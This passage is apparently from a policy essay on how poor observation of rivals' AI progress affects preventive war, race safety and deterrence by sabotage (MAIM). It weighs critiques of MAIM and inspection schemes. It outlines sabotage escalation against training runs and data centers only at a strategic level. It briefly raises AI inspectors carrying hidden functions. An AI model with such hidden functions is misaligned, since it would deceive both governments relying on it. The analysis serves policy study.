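*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) analyzes a state that can invest in military power and an adversary that can attack before the investment pays off. If the adversary can see the investment perfectly, its threat of war deters the investment and there is peace. If the investment may go undetected, the first state is tempted to finish it and present the new balance of power as an accomplished fact. The adversary knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence of an investment.

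A simplified game with invented payoffs shows how good observation has to be. A rival decides whether to run a secret project, and loses 5 if it does. The watcher finds proof of a real project half the time and never finds false proof. It then strikes or waits. If it strikes, each side loses 20. If nobody stops the project, the rival gains 50 and the watcher loses 100.

The watcher always strikes when it has proof. Without proof, striking is worthwhile only if the chance of a project is at least 20 percent. If the watcher never struck without proof, the rival would always run the project, and if it always struck, the rival never would. In equilibrium, the rival runs the project a third of the time, and the watcher strikes two-thirds of the time when it has no proof. In 44 percent of all games, the watcher strikes a rival that has no project, and in 6 percent, a project succeeds in secret.

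In this example, if the chance of finding proof rises above 64 percent, the rival is better off not starting a project, even if the watcher never strikes without proof. The watcher then doesn't strike either, so peace requires good but not perfect observation.

When strikes cost the watcher less, it acts on weaker suspicion and is wrong more often, so lowering the cost is no substitute for better observation. At a cost of 20, four out of five strikes without proof hit a rival that has no project, and at a cost of 10, nine out of ten do. A low-cost, deniable cyberattack could therefore lead to more mistakes than a high-cost missile strike.

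*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) extends the problem over time. One state invests in a nuclear program, and another sees its efforts and progress imperfectly. In an earlier version, a chapter Coe wrote with Bas for *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012), the program has two stages and advances by chance. In each period the watcher may learn whether the rival is investing, which stage the program has reached, both or neither.

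If the watcher would attack on discovering the second stage, it waits until then. Its suspicion grows with every period that brings no reassuring report, and after enough of them it attacks without having discovered the second stage. Depending on chance, the watcher attacks at the right time, starts a war on a mistaken suspicion, or is surprised by the rival's bomb.

Better intelligence makes mistaken wars less likely in this model. But Coe finds that if the intelligence was poor to begin with, a slight improvement can make the rival more likely to get the bomb. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains that a better-informed watcher will more often see that a program has made little progress. The watcher may then relax and give the program a chance to succeed.

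Bas and Coe also tested the model against 219 historical cases. According to Chicago Policy Review, the chance of a preventive attack in peacetime was about 6 percent when estimates put success less than four years away, and 1.9 percent when they put it further off. Governments seem to wait until success looks close, though they seldom attack even then. AI capabilities change within months, so a government would have much less time to decide whether success was close.

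A deal could spare both sides a war if the watcher can catch cheating often enough. For a program known to be in its final stage, Coe derives the condition

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *C* ≥ *λ* × *S*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a cheating rival succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that the watcher detects the cheating, *C* is the value a war would destroy per period, and *S* is the shift in power success would bring. The left side is the cheater's expected punishment, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The watcher's threat of war must also be credible.

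Suppose *C* is 10 percent of what the two states are bargaining over and *S* is 30 percent. If cheating has a 20 percent chance of success per period, a deal can hold only if the watcher has at least a 50 percent chance of detecting it. If cheating has a 40 percent chance of success, the temptation is 12 percent and the expected punishment can't exceed 10 percent, so no deal holds even with perfect detection. A rival that progresses fast enough can therefore make a deal impossible, however good the inspectors are.

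In another paper, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or close to success, and unlikely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep building. A government that promises to negotiate once a rival reaches some level of AI capability may likewise give the rival a reason to reach it.

### When knowing the score makes a race more dangerous

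Even without a war, knowing a rival's position can increase the risk of an accident. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

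Suppose there are two teams, each with a capability equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and each thinks a victory by the other would be as bad as a disaster. The model then gives these results:

| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Both | 42% |

If both teams know both capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it chose a higher level, the other team could overtake it by skipping safety altogether. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. An equally close race would have been safe if neither team had known either team's capability.

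Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that teams compete harder when they learn they are evenly matched, but can ease off when they learn that one of them is far ahead. Evidence that China is two months behind the United States could therefore make both countries less careful, while evidence of a two-year gap could make them more careful.

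These models probably understate the danger of not knowing a rival's capabilities. The modeled teams know the range of capabilities their rival might have and reason calmly about it. A real government that can't observe its rival may assume the worst, as American officials did during the missile gap. The modeled teams also can't negotiate with or sabotage each other, both of which depend on observation.

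### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on rivals watching each other. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use it to dominate other states, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. States would therefore sabotage any project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage them from trying to build it.

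The sabotage would start with espionage and escalate to covert interference, such as hackers quietly degrading a training run. Open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply would follow, then missiles, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think states couldn't easily protect their projects, because a buried data center would take three to five times as long to build. They also consider espionage easy, since an unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most companies.

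Arnold raises four objections. Chips, computing power and data centers may be poor measures of progress, because better algorithms also matter, as DeepSeek showed. A breakthrough may come faster than foreign agencies can detect it. Agencies would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, several more in Europe, and Chinese ones that are probably harder to infiltrate. Finally, espionage can cause a crisis, because an agency that can read a rival's files to judge its progress can also steal them to catch up. Arnold imagines China buying chips for a national cloud service, and the United States sabotaging the project after mistaking it for an attempt to build superintelligence.

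In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI doubts that there is a usable red line. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. MIRI replies that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that companies will approach it gradually, with no obvious crossing point. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can add more abilities after training. MIRI also finds the plan circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government can't tell when to carry out the threat.

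It also argues that sabotage is unlikely to stop a project. A developer can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast AI with nuclear missiles, whose launch is unmistakable and visible in time to react. Washington might also dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Beijing might not dare to act on its threat. They also describe a risky alternative in which the United States makes its progress hard to see and threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage.

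*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), makes a different objection. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage gives the state little reason to stop.

### Which objections the reply answers

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give these critics a good answer to part of the comparison with nuclear weapons. MAIM relies on preventing a project rather than retaliating after an attack, so the saboteur doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike, and the deterrent works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. But the victim may still guess who did it and strike back, so Beijing still has its reason for caution.

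RAND's objection has a partial answer. The threat would apply mainly to the most dangerous methods, such as automated research, so a rival could switch to a slower method and lose less than if it lost its whole program. The threat would work better on a state that can succeed without the forbidden method than on one that thinks the method is its only chance of catching up.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line can deter without a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly what would provoke nuclear retaliation, yet no cyberattack has taken down its power grid. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that red lines are vague, but not to the complaint that foreign governments can't monitor them. Everyone would notice a blackout, whereas automated research inside a data center might look from outside like ordinary use of the same chips.

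One answer to the objection about speed is that a recursion is projected to take months to years to produce superintelligence. If it took six months, and a foreign agency needed 113 days to produce a usable report, as METR did for its review of Anthropic, the government would have about ten weeks to decide and act. If the recursion took three months, the report would come too late. METR also had permission from the company it was reviewing, which a foreign agency would not have.

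Hendrycks and Khoja agree with Arnold and RAND that poor observation makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They may be right, and their proposals for talks, clear escalation steps and verification could make such a race less dangerous. But this doesn't show that MAIM would work. The threat in the game above deters only if the watcher detects the project often enough, and Hendrycks and Khoja don't show that governments can do that today.

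*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that a rival that hardens its projects against sabotage reveals its hostile intentions. But the paper urges states to protect their models from criminals and terrorists. Better locks and stricter staff checks would keep out foreign agents too, so hardening is weak evidence of hostility. A data center deep underground would be stronger evidence, because that depth is useful against missiles but unnecessary against ordinary thieves.

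MIRI's own proposal deals with the circularity more directly. It would move the red line back to activities outsiders can monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. This in effect sets a lower trigger because observation is slow, and MIRI accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

Mazarr and Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, have also proposed strategies that depend less on catching a rival in time. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient. A resilient country has less reason to strike on a rumor because it can survive a rival's temporary lead.

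### Letting the rival see more

Governments could also reduce the danger by showing each other more. But in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they help the other side attack, and that sometimes no level of inspection does both. One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War, where inspectors who could confirm that weapons were gone would also learn things that would help an enemy plan an attack.

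Inspections of AI data centers would have the same problem. An inspector who checks what a data center is doing may also learn how its cooling and power systems work, which MAIM's saboteurs would want to know. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect code and commands on site and report only whether the facility is creating dangerous new models, though they call the idea speculative. The inspected country would worry that the AI had hidden functions, and the other country would worry that someone had tampered with it.

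If such inspections worked, they could shorten the observation lag considerably. The last section's example assumed a lag of eight months, five of them because the developer withheld its model. Quarterly inspections would find a new model after a month and a half on average, reducing the total lag to four and a half months. With a twelve-month response and task horizons doubling every four months, the trigger could rise from a task horizon of 5 hours to one of 9.

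Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company and can see models before release. METR's temporary review of Anthropic shows what they might learn. A permanent team wouldn't have to arrange access for each review and could report on a model within days of its first internal use. But the team would also see research methods, unreleased scores and plans. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, and a company would insist on at least as much secrecy if the readers included a rival government.

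Evaluators embedded in American companies would tell Washington nothing about Chinese models, and Beijing would learn only what they published. Beijing might also distrust American evaluators who reported that American models were no longer improving quickly. Embedded evaluators could shorten both governments' observation lags only if both countries had them and agreed on a short list of results to publish.

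The US–China AI channel announced in September 2026 could shorten a different part of the lag. An official who sees a worrying building or test result could ask about it directly instead of waiting months for more evidence, and a good explanation could prevent a false alarm. Another exchange is due by November, but even if it goes as planned, each government will hear only what the other chooses to say. A government with a secret project would deny it as readily as one without, so a denial alone has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Asking is also risky because it reveals what the asking government has noticed, and perhaps how.

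| Arrangement | Delay it could shorten | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | The wait for a withheld model to become public | The site's layout and weak points, its workloads, perhaps its code |
| Embedded evaluators | Collection and testing, and the wait for release if they report promptly | Unreleased models, research methods, company plans |
| US–China channel | Interpretation of an ambiguous sign | What each government has noticed about the other |

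The channel would be more useful if governments used it to make statements the other side could check. Beijing could say in advance how much power a new data center will use and when it will open, and American analysts could compare that with satellite images. The images would eventually show most of this anyway, so Beijing would give away little, and Washington would learn whether it can trust Beijing's statements. Neither country could check a building's purpose this way.
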